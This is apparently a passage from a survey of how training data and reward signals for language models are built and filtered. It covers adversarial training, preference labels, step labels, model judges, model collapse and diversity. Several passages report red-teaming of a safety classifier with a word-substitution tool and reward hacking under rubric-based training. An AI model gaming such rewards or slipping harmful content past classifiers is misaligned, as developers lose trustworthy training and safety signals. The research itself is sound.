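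### Searching for rare failures

Finding mistakes quickly does not necessarily make them rare. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a model that almost never failed at one simple task. They had a language model continue fan fiction by one sentence and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which a character gets hurt. The classifier failed when it let an injury through.

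Contractors attacked the classifier in stages, and the researchers retrained it on the results. At first the contractors wrote examples unaided. GPT-3 then paraphrased their successful attacks. Finally, the contractors got a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. Clicking a word brought up plausible replacements from another language model, ranked by how much they lowered the score. The contractor had to make sure the passage still described an injury, and other people checked the label.

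The researchers timed how long contractors took to find one failure. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Minutes per failure without the tool | Minutes per failure with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After all three kinds of attack | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

The tool saved the contractors more than a third of their time in both cases, and training roughly doubled the time they needed. The earlier classifiers also misclassified most of the remaining failures, so the training doesn't seem to have created many new weaknesses of the kind seen with AdaTest.

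On ordinary text, however, the training made no visible difference. Of 2,447 injurious continuations in a random test set, the original classifier missed two, and the retrained ones missed two or three. With two misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test couldn't have detected even a halving of the rate. The miss rate was low largely because the classifiers used a strict threshold, rejecting anything with a score above roughly 0.2%, including about a quarter of harmless continuations.

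Later that year, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* called the tone of the original announcement too positive. After publication, a researcher using the tool needed about 40 minutes to get the final classifier to accept a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The contractors' examples had mostly been borderline, such as a hint that somebody's throat had been cut the day before. They had been told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury barely noticeable.

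Redwood Research also suspects that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. If so, the doubled times show that the classifier became harder to fool with familiar methods, but give little evidence of how it handles injuries described in other ways. The researchers suggest rewarding contractors for finding glaring failures and retraining much more often, so that a trick stops working soon after someone finds it.

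### Turning choices into a training signal

Many requests have no single correct answer to check. For these, developers commonly show a person two answers from a model and ask which is better. The choices then train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answers A and B have the same score, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50%. If A scores two points more, the chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The reward model can then score far more answers than people could read.

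*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this in six rounds. Annotators talked with the models and compared two answers at each turn, usually from models with different training. They rated the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, and Meta discarded comparisons with the last two ratings. Annotators could then edit the preferred answer or tell the model how to improve it. This produced rankings of three answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

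An edit can supply a good answer when both original answers are poor. A preference shows only which of the two is less poor, so a reward model trained on such pairs is not trained on a good answer to that prompt. Adding the edited answer also gives a ranking of three answers, which contains three comparisons instead of one, although it takes an annotator more time.

Meta used the judgments in two ways. For each prompt, the current model wrote 10 to 30 answers, the reward model picked the best, and the next model trained on it. Meta also used direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. For this it used mainly the newest comparisons, because they resemble what the current model writes. Judgments of a model's output therefore go out of date as the model improves, and they become less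 useful for finding its weak points. Annotators had to write harder prompts after each round.

To train the model to use tools such as a search engine, annotators judged every message in a conversation. They chose between two candidates, or edited one if both had serious faults. The conversation then continued from the approved message, so an early mistake didn't spoil the later turns.

People still do this kind of work for the leading companies. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to judge ChatGPT's answers to real users. A contractor reads the conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. Writing the summary first presumably makes contractors judge the answers against the user's request. Some instructions are meant to make ChatGPT less flattering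 and less likely to present itself as human. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Real conversations cover what people ask, which invented prompts may not, but users rarely expect a stranger to read them. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI runs a filter to remove personal details, though it acknowledges that some get through.

### Written feedback and edits

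A preference doesn't show what was wrong with the losing answer. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also collected explanations, from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Three to five people each wrote a short critique of an answer, without help from language models. The researchers kept the three critiques that agreed most about how helpful the answer was, and a separate group used them to edit it. The editors didn't receive answers that most critics found perfect, or answers that most found useless, since those needed rewriting from scratch.

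At first, many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Their edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. Edits that followed the critiques lengthened the answers slightly. Wang and colleagues had the bad edits redone. They also used the rejected versions as training data, pairing each with an acceptable edit of the same answer.

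They trained one model to write critiques and another to edit. When trained only on good edits, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critique identified clear faults. Human edits keep most of the original wording, so copying the whole answer imitates them fairly well. They stopped the copying by training the model further on pairs in which the losing example was either an unchanged answer or a bad edit.

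The benefit for finished answers depended on the starting model. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with automatic scoring, one round of critique and editing raised Llama 3.3's score from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger model's score rose only from 85.0 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error. Eight annotators then compared the stronger model's answers with those from a version that generated many critiques and drafts. On 44 usable prompts, they judged the latter version's answers better 16 times, worse 7 times and about the same 21 times. With so few prompts, that difference could be due to chance.

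### Marking a wrong solution step by step

In mathematics a program can often check the final answer, but that doesn't show where a solution went wrong. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early attempt to locate these errors, asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each of a model's solutions to school math problems. It removed about a fifth of the data because the annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left labels for 1,560 solutions.

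Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did this on a much larger scale at OpenAI, with harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative and stopped at the first negative one. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route to it. Before the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. During that phase, the researchers mixed in more questions whose correct labels they knew.

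The labels train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.95 at every step scores about 0.60. If one of those steps had a probability of 0.2 instead, the score would be about 0.13.

Lightman and colleagues showed labellers convincing wrong solutions, which the current reward model scored highly but which ended in the wrong answer. Most random solutions had obvious errors, so labelling them would have wasted time. The reward model must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each convincing solution, unless the automatic answer check was wrong. The researchers retrained the reward model after each of ten batches and used it to choose the next.

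The researchers tested the result on 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A model wrote 100 solutions to each question, and a reward model chose one. The reward model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for one trained only on whether final answers were right. Taking the most common answer gave 61.3%. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the type of label may not explain the whole difference between them. In a smaller experiment with identical solutions, step labels were still clearly better. That experiment also suggested that choosing convincing wrong solutions to label makes each label about 2.6 times as useful. But the large reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably people spot subtle errors.

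In some 2026 projects, a program or model marks the steps and people check only a sample. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports that researchers examined 50 attempts by a model to answer questions with a search engine, and their step labels agreed with the marking model's 84% of the time. For *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), people inspected 450 automatic labels and changed 46, about 10%. Checking samples this small gives a rough error rate but leaves nearly all the wrong labels in the training data.

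### What is lost when one side is missing

A dataset made up only of failures misrepresents the task, as Kaushik and colleagues found when they trained BERT only on questions it had answered incorrectly. PRM800K is also mostly failures, with only 14.2% of its solutions reaching the right answer. A reward model that learned from whole solutions could be right 86% of the time by labelling every solution wrong, and Lightman and colleagues avoided training their answer-based model on this data alone. Labelling each step largely solves the problem, because a failed solution usually contains several correct steps before the first mistake. In PRM800K, 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

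Keeping only successes causes different problems. A solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a filter that checks only the answer will keep it. Strict filters also remove the hardest material. Suppose a set of programming prompts is half easy and half hard, and the model's answers pass a check 90% of the time on the easy prompts and 10% on the hard ones. With one attempt per prompt, hard prompts fall from half of the data to a tenth. Ten independent attempts at each prompt would raise their share to about 39%, but some hard prompts would still have no passing answer.

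The developers of Llama 3 used earlier versions of the model to judge whether its answers to programming prompts were correct and well written, and kept only those that passed on both counts. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, this filtering at first made the next model worse on benchmarks, mainly because it removed so many difficult prompts. The developers got the best results by revising answers to some of the hardest prompts until the answers passed.

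## The case for replacing people with automatic filters

For Llama 3, Meta let a model decide which of its programming answers were good enough to train on. Supporters of automatic filters would do the same with most kinds of data, because human review is slow, costly and less consistent than it looks. Reviewing WANLI's drafts cost about forty times as much as producing them, and the two reviewers still disagreed on nearly a quarter of the labels. Longer texts are harder to judge consistently. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business-school cases each wrote a marking scheme for the same questions. The schemes averaged 10.7 items, and two schemes for the same question differed by an average of 3.6 items. In one case, the graders' scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

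Model judges are cheap compared with people. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research agents, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark 2,304 reports for an average of $0.27 each. People also marked 12 of the reports, which had about 300 requirements each.

WANLI's automatic stage only chose which drafts people would see. In the projects below, the filter makes the final decision.

### A critic trained on 10,000 judgments

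*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) used a large model's output to train a smaller one, a method called distillation. The method is "symbolic" because the knowledge passes between the models as readable text. The project started from ATOMIC, a human-written collection of everyday causes and effects. In a typical entry, X starts running and so gets in shape.

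GPT-3 wrote 165,000 events, and a smaller version of it wrote ten inferences for each event under each of seven relations, such as what the person involved needed beforehand or how they felt afterwards. After removing duplicates and fragments, the researchers had 6.46 million entries, while the human-written set had 609,000 for the same relations. They estimate that the new entries cost about $6,000 in total and the human-written ones about $40,000.

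People then judged 10,000 random entries, with one person per entry. The researchers trained a RoBERTa model on 8,000 of these judgments and kept the rest for tuning and testing. This model, the critic, scored every entry, and the researchers discarded those below a chosen cutoff. The critic catches clumsy wording and entries that make no sense as a whole, such as one in which X can't find his shirt and is therefore wearing a shirt. Three crowd workers rated each entry in a sample to measure the result.

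| Dataset | Entries (millions) | Rated acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 | 86.8% |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 | 78.5% |
| GPT-3, most lenient cutoff | 5.1 | 88.4% |
| GPT-3, second cutoff | 4.4 | 91.5% |
| GPT-3, third cutoff | 3.0 | 95.3% |
| GPT-3, strictest cutoff | 2.5 | 96.4% |

Even the most lenient cutoff produced a dataset that was more accurate than the human-written one and eight times as large. Stricter cutoffs discard many good entries. The figures imply that the strictest one removed about 4 million entries, of which roughly 2.7 million were acceptable. The strictest version was still the best for training. A GPT-2 model trained on it wrote acceptable inferences 87.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% after training on the unfiltered data and 81.5% after training on the human-written data. The rate for GPT-3 itself was 73.3%. Filtering also raised the share of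 entries with clearly distinct wording from 68% to 80%, so the critic wasn't simply keeping the blandest ones.

These results are strong evidence that a few thousand judgments can replace millions, at least for one-line statements about ordinary life. However, the people who rated the final data followed much the same procedure as those whose judgments trained the critic. If both groups tended to overlook some fault, it would stay in the data without lowering the score. The raters also agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.41.

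### Filtering by rule

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used no trained critic in *Self-Instruct*. They wanted to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions using examples it had written itself. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks. They then prompted GPT-3 for new instructions by showing it eight existing ones, six written by people and two it had generated earlier. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction. For classification tasks, they had it choose the label before writing the input, because otherwise it tended to write inputs that all had the same label, such as only grammatical sentences for a task about finding grammatical errors.

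Simple rules filtered out instructions that mentioned images or graphs or were too long or short, outputs that repeated the input, and identical inputs with different outputs. They also removed any instruction whose ROUGE-L similarity to an existing one was 0.7 or more. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. "Write a poem about a dog" and "Write a poem about a cat" share five words out of six, which gives 0.83, so the rules would reject the second. "Compose some verses on a puppy" would pass, although it means almost the same thing as the first.

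None of these rules can detect a wrong answer. The filtered dataset had 52,445 instructions, and one of the researchers checked one example for each of 200 instructions. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of these examples, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%, and 54% had no fault in any part.

Training on this data nevertheless raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained with human-labelled data. Before training, GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop, so it could learn a lot about the form of an answer even from wrong ones. The errors still did some harm, since GPT-3 did 10% better when trained on a version in which a better model had rewritten all the outputs. A model that already follows instructions would presumably gain much less from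 examples that are nearly half faulty.

### Running the code and marking against a rubric

In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly used filters that check the answer itself. In mathematics, a program can compare the final result with a known one, and in programming, it can run the code. Developers use the outcome to select training examples or as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a model that learns to judge whether a coding agent has completed its task. For 91.3% of its training data, the label comes from unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as intended. The model receives +1 when its judgment matches the test result and −1 when it doesn't. Nobody has to read the agent's work to produce these labels, but they are only as accurate as the tests.

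Most writing has no such test, so developers use a rubric, a list of specific requirements, and have a model judge check each one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a program checks the requirements that have an exact answer, and a model judges the rest. Models can also write the rubrics. In *Rubricon* (2026), a model trained on 1,204 health questions with machine-written rubrics did better on 500 new questions than one trained with rubrics from a rival generator. Experts wrote the rubrics for the new questions, so the gain didn't come only from learning to satisfy machine-written rubrics.

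*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares model judges with people. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese technology company Tencent, collected 2,458 cases, each with one requirement and either a long research report or the full record of a coding agent's work. Two groups of people labelled every case separately, and the researchers settled the disagreements. Scores are balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on requirements that were met and accuracy on those that weren't.

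| Material | Average length (tokens) | Best model judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 7,100 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| Coding records | 49,400 | 89.4 | 90.5 |

The best models judge about as well as trained people on fairly clear questions. The result applies only to such questions because the researchers had removed requirements that were ambiguous or a matter of taste, about 6% of the original list. The comparison slightly favours people, because any label on which both groups agreed counted as correct, even if both were wrong. The labelling took about 500 hours, or some 12 minutes per case.

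The remaining errors can be subtle. In one case, based on a real example, an assistant was required not to mention its hidden instructions. It refused to reveal a password-like key, but mentioned a secret rule from those instructions in its refusal. The model judge detected the refusal and passed the response.

### Where people remain

Recent reports from Tencent and other research groups suggest that people now mostly set and check the standard, while models apply it. For example, people wrote the rubrics that Peng and colleagues used. People also provide labels for testing whether a model judge can be trusted. Six graduate students and three experienced researchers spent about 800 hours on this labeling for *OSReward* (2026), which tests models that judge computer-using agents. For *DRBench Pro*, ten PhD-level annotators checked the model judge on 12 reports.

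During training itself, human checks can be very sparse. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), collecting human feedback throughout such training is infeasible. Instead, two of its authors scored 24 randomly chosen steps, and their scores differed from the automatic judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. A check this small would reveal a badly broken judge, but not one that fails on a rare type of answer.

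People also revise the rubrics. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of agent safety, rubrics that people had revised were generally stricter than the ones models wrote, which suggests that models tend to leave loopholes. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), Kim, Islamaj and colleagues had GPT-4o mark disease names in medical abstracts and sort them into four categories. Its F1 was 0.36 with a short prompt and 0.46 with the guidelines written for human annotators. F1 rose to 0.50 when a model revised the guidelines after studying GPT-4o's mistakes, and to 0.58 when a person revised them. The model's revision did slightly better if the categories were ignored (0.73 against 0.71), so the person's advantage came from explaining the categories, where the guidelines depended on conventions that a newcomer wouldn't guess.

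Direct human judgment hasn't disappeared from the largest companies either, as OpenAI's use of hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers shows.

### Training on model output repeatedly

If models both write and filter the data, mistakes could build up from one generation to the next. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens without a filter. It defines model collapse as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next one's training data. Models first lose rare material, and later their output may bear little resemblance to the original data.

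Rare material can disappear from training data even when the model writing the data has no fault. Suppose one sentence in a thousand contains a regional idiom, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 sentences for its successor, the chance that the idiom never appears is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a successor trained only on those sentences can't learn it.

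Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well and sometimes wrote passages that the first model would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the decline was minor.

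Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the danger of model collapse has been exaggerated. They found eight definitions of it in 28 papers, some incompatible. In the Wikipedia experiment, for instance, the models' error levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, which is a collapse by some definitions but not by others. They also consider it unrealistic to assume, as many of the most alarming results do, that developers delete all their old data after each round. They do think the loss of rare material is a real threat. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also reports that adding to the real data, instead of replacing it, reduces the problem. This is a good reason to keep human-written text, but it doesn't justify having people review every draft.

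### How good the verifier has to be

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) added a verifier, meaning anything that accepts or rejects a draft. In one experiment, a model learned from 200,000 solved examples to calculate a matrix's eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. It got 20.2% of new problems right to within 1%. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was right for 60.4% of problems, but the one it rated most probable was right for only 19.2%, so the model often produced a right answer that it couldn't pick out.

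The researchers then trained new models on up to 10 million of its answers. Without a verifier, the new models did worse than the model that wrote the answers, but with an exact check, accuracy nearly doubled.

They also worked out how good a verifier has to be in a simplified case with two possible labels. Let p be the share of drafts with a wrong label, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct draft, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, training succeeds if

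p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

This is the same as (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means that correct drafts must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 drafts are wrong (p = 0.6), and the verifier keeps 80% of the correct drafts (φ = 0.8) and 40% of the wrong ones (ψ = 0.4). That leaves 320 correct drafts and 240 wrong ones. The limit on p is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, so training succeeds. If the verifier kept 60% of the wrong drafts, 360 would remain, the limit would drop to 0.57, and training would fail. With no verifier, φ and ψ are both 1 and the limit is 0.5.

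So a verifier can make many mistakes and still be useful. In the theory, accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% at the limit. This doesn't happen with real data, and a training set that is 43% wrong would usually do harm. But the limit did predict which verifiers worked better in the experiments.

A verifier needs to separate good drafts from bad, and being good at the task doesn't guarantee that it can. Feng and colleagues showed this with news summaries written by Llama 2. Training on the summaries to which Llama 2 assigned the highest probability produced a better model than the original. Selecting with Llama 3, a better summariser, worked about as well as selecting at random. Keeping the summaries closest to those written by professionals worked best, but that requires a human-written summary of every article.

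### What an automatic judge can miss

Feng and colleagues' condition treats all drafts of a given label alike, but real verifiers judge some kinds of draft better than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 drafts involve sarcasm, 60 of these are wrong, and the verifier accepts all 100 because it can't detect sarcasm. If it handles the other 900 as before, it keeps 328 correct drafts and 276 wrong ones overall, so the condition still holds. But among the sarcastic drafts, wrong labels outnumber correct ones by 60 to 40. A critic trained on human judgments can acquire this blind spot from the people who made those judgments, or from a sample with too few sarcastic examples.

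Repetition makes this worse. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied models that retrain many times on their own output after a verifier has filtered it. In one experiment, a model that had seen only 500 images of handwritten digits drew much clearer ones after 40 rounds with the verifier, and far worse ones without it. But their mathematical analysis of a simple statistical model shows that retraining eventually pulls the model towards the verifier's own estimates. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. The same analysis applies to a human verifier, so it supports bringing in new information but not human review specifically.

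A model judge's high agreement with people may also mean less than it seems. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually validate model judges against human ratings that are themselves inconsistent. In one popular set of rated summaries, people scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries. Later studies asked models to score fluency from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, often one summary at a time, and sometimes with a different definition or none. Model judges also tend to confuse separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance. This objection is weaker for requirements as specific as those Peng and colleagues tested.

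Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but strong judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had improved the qualities listed in the rubric but worsened others. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports a better outcome with a rubric based on subject experts' knowledge. Two judges that had a reference answer but not the rubric also scored the trained models higher. Checking results with judges that don't have the rubric is worthwhile whenever a rubric supplies the reward, though these judges were models too.

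### Sending people the doubtful cases

A compromise is to let a model label most of the data and send people only the examples it is likely to get wrong. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CoAnnotating*, found these by asking ChatGPT the same question in seven ways, for example as an instruction, as a multiple-choice question, and as a leading question that suggested an answer. They measured the disagreement among its answers by their entropy:

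u = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

where p(y) is the share of the seven answers that give label y. Seven identical answers have an entropy of 0, and a four-to-three split has an entropy of 0.68. People label the examples with the highest entropy.

The researchers tested this on six datasets by training RoBERTa on the combined labels. The table shows its F1, multiplied by 100.

| Task | People label everything | ChatGPT labels the 40% with the lowest entropy | ChatGPT labels a random 40% | ChatGPT labels everything |
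|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 88.2 | 88.2 | 85.8 | 82.6 |
| Type of question | 92.1 | 87.4 | 86.1 | 75.8 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.4 | 79.8 | 74.4 | 65.9 |
| Is a word used in the same sense in two tweets? | 57.5 | 56.9 | 53.2 | 42.0 |
| A tweet's stance on abortion | 60.2 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Will a conversation turn hostile? | 71.3 | 64.2 | 54.5 | 54.1 |

Choosing by entropy beat choosing at random on every task. On news topics, it cut the cost by a third with no loss of quality. On stance and hostile conversations, any use of ChatGPT lowered the score. These figures come from a 2023 model, and a current one could probably take on a larger share of the work.

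The method of finding doubtful cases, which was to vary the prompt, is of more lasting interest. It worked better than asking ChatGPT how confident it was, because ChatGPT gave 94.3% of the news stories a confidence of 0.8 or more. It also worked better than repeating one prompt seven times, because the answers rarely changed. But varied prompts can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, so those mistakes never reach a person. The experiment also treated the human labels as correct, so it couldn't count cases in which ChatGPT was right and people were wrong.

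In 2024, researchers at Megagon Labs described a separate verifier for this job. A model labels each example and explains its choice, and the verifier then scores the label using 150 features of the text, the label and the explanation. People relabel the examples with the lowest scores. The verifier found wrong labels better than a common method based on the model's own probabilities. On SNLI pairs, people labelled more accurately when they saw the model's label and explanation than when they worked alone, but on a stance task seeing them made no significant difference. When the model was wrong, seeing its label made people less accurate.

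Whether this division of work helps depends on how accurately people label the hard cases. Suppose a model mislabels 1,500 of 10,000 examples, and a verifier picks out 2,000 that include 900 of the errors. If people label 90% of those 2,000 correctly, 800 errors remain: 600 in the examples they didn't see and 200 of their own. Labeling all 10,000 with the same accuracy would leave 1,000 errors and take five times the work. But doubtful cases are often hard for people too, as WANLI's disputed pairs were. If people label only 70% of the 2,000 correctly, 1,200 errors remain. At 55%, the model's own accuracy on these examples, the total is 1,500, the same as without human labeling.

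## Does model drafting make data more varied or less?

Whoever reviews the drafts, person or program, changes how common each kind of example is. If a model drafts kind i in a share pᵢ of cases, and the reviewer accepts a share aᵢ of those drafts, the kind's share of the finished dataset is

qᵢ = pᵢaᵢ / (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + p₃a₃ + …)

The denominator is the overall acceptance rate, so a kind of draft becomes more common only if the reviewer accepts it more often than the average draft.

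Suppose a bank has a model draft example messages to train a chatbot. One reviewer accepts 90% of the drafts about account balances, which are simple and usually correct, and 60% of the rest. Another reviewer has seen enough messages about balances and accepts only 20% of them, but 80% of the rest.

| Kind of message | Share of drafts | Share after the first reviewer | Share after the second reviewer |
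|---|---|---|---|
| Account balances | 70% | 78% | 37% |
| Lost cards | 25% | 19% | 53% |
| Disputed payments | 5% | 4% | 11% |
| The account of someone who has died | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Effective number of kinds | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The effective number of kinds is the exponential of the entropy. It is 3 when three kinds are equally common, and it falls as one kind becomes more common than the others. The same drafts become less varied after the first reviewer filters them and more varied after the second does.

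The second reviewer discards 62% of the drafts. Some of this waste is unavoidable, because even if a reviewer accepts every draft of one kind, that kind's share can grow only by a factor of 1 divided by the overall acceptance rate. Raising disputed payments from 5% to 25% would mean discarding at least four drafts in five.

Neither reviewer can produce a message about someone who has died. A person has to write one, edit another draft into one, or put one in the prompt. WANLI relied on prompts seeded with rare patterns from MultiNLI, and its automatic filter then worked rather like the second reviewer.

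### Making the drafts more varied

A developer can also get more of the rare kinds by changing how the model drafts. Chung and colleagues tried two ways to do this with GPT-3 on eight classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline is clickbait, which of six emotions a tweet expresses, or which part of a medical abstract a sentence belongs to. Each prompt named a type of text and a label, such as a movie review with positive sentiment. GPT-3 wrote 5,600 examples per training set for most tasks.

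One method was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely words. If the model gives word i the probability pᵢ, sampling at temperature T picks it with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose three words have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. At a temperature of 0.3, the lowest in the study, the model picks them 97%, 3% and 0.01% of the time. At 1.3, the highest, it picks them 63%, 29% and 8% of the time. The other method, logit suppression, lowered the probability of the 100 words GPT-3 had already used most often.

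Logit suppression and high temperature both increased the average distance between the examples' embeddings and made the labels less accurate. Logit suppression reduced label accuracy more. BERT models trained on the data still improved with either method, but using both worked no better than high temperature alone.

Some tasks went against the trend. GPT-3's tweets became more alike at a temperature of 1.3, where about 3,000 began with "I'm so", compared with about 840 at moderate temperatures. When writing background sentences for medical abstracts, GPT-3 often began with "The purpose of this study was", which belongs under a different label. Higher temperatures made these labels more accurate because GPT-3 repeated this mistake less often.

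Chung and colleagues then corrected the labels, using a model in place of the person who would normally do this. For seven tasks they used a BERT model trained on the original dataset, and for movie reviews they used GPT-3 itself. On data made with both high temperature and suppression, correcting every label raised the trained models' accuracy by 14.4 percentage points. On data made with neither, correction often made the labels much more accurate but improved the trained model only a little. Accurate labels seem to help more when the texts are varied.

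Checking a small sample also helped. The researchers corrected 180 labels, trained simple classifiers on them, and used the classifiers to relabel the rest. After relabeling, models trained on the most varied data overtook GPT-3 working from a few examples, on average across the tasks.

The 14.4 points may overstate what hired people would achieve. The BERT models were trained on the same datasets that supplied the test questions, so their labels followed each test's conventions. A crowd worker with a page of guidelines would know those conventions less well, but might also catch mistakes that BERT makes.

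Discarding drafts had no consistent effect on accuracy and sometimes reduced diversity. One of the researchers looked through 360 examples per task for texts that didn't belong, such as a "movie review" consisting only of a title. For the four tasks with at least five such texts, the researchers trained classifiers to remove similar ones from the whole dataset. These results are weak evidence against discarding in general, since the classifier for headlines had only five bad examples to learn from. But correcting a draft's label instead of discarding the draft keeps its unusual text in the dataset.

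### Writers who share a model

People who all work from one model may end up with similar texts, even if each draft is good. In an early test, Padmakumar and He (2023, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*) had 38 freelance writers produce 300 short essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. A third of the essays were written without a model, a third with suggestions from the original GPT-3, and a third with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. Writers could press a key to see five continuations. They accepted one about 70% of the time, and about a third of the finished text came from the model.

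Essays on the same topic were more alike when the writers used InstructGPT. The average overlap between their main points, measured with ROUGE-L, was 0.166, compared with 0.154 for people working alone. Repeats made up 2.3% of all five-word sequences, compared with 0.9% in essays written alone. Essays written with the original GPT-3 were not significantly more alike than those written alone.

The similarity came from the text InstructGPT supplied. Its five suggestions resembled one another more than GPT-3's did (0.20 against 0.11), while the words people typed themselves were as varied as usual. Writers could reject all five suggestions, so they acted partly as filters, but their choices did not cancel out the similarity among the suggestions. The effect was small, though, and both models are several years old.

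In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked which part of the writing a person should do if a model does the rest. They split story writing into six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Each stage went to a different person or to a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo. The study had 333 participants and produced 427 stories and drafts from four prompts. It measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between the embeddings of stories written from the same prompt.

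People working without the model scored 0.53 for diversity, and the model working alone scored 0.19. The researchers then gave people one job in an otherwise automated chain:

| The people's job | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Revising the story | 0.40 |
| Planning it | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft from the model's plan | 0.28 |
| Reviewing it | 0.21 |

Stories with human reviewers were not statistically significantly more diverse than those the model wrote alone, and the model's revisions mostly did not reflect the reviewers' comments. First versions were similarly diverse whether they came from human plans or human drafts, but the model's revisions then removed about twice as much diversity from the chains with human drafts. A plan fixes the events of the story, and the model tended to keep events while rewording sentences. Paraphrases made up 44% of its changes in the chains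 without people, while people working without a model more often cut or transformed parts of the story.

More varied stories sometimes received lower ratings. Independent raters scored the stories for creativity on a seven-point scale, giving the model's stories an average of 5.1, the people's stories 4.4, and stories that people revised 4.5. Stories that people planned did not score significantly lower than the model's.

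This study doesn't test human filters directly, because the reviewers couldn't reject a story or choose among several. It suggests that people add variety mainly by adding content. The size of the gap in variety between people and models is less certain, because the study used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, at a low temperature. A higher temperature or a different persona for each copy made the model's stories more varied, but still less so than people's.

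### Drafting with several models

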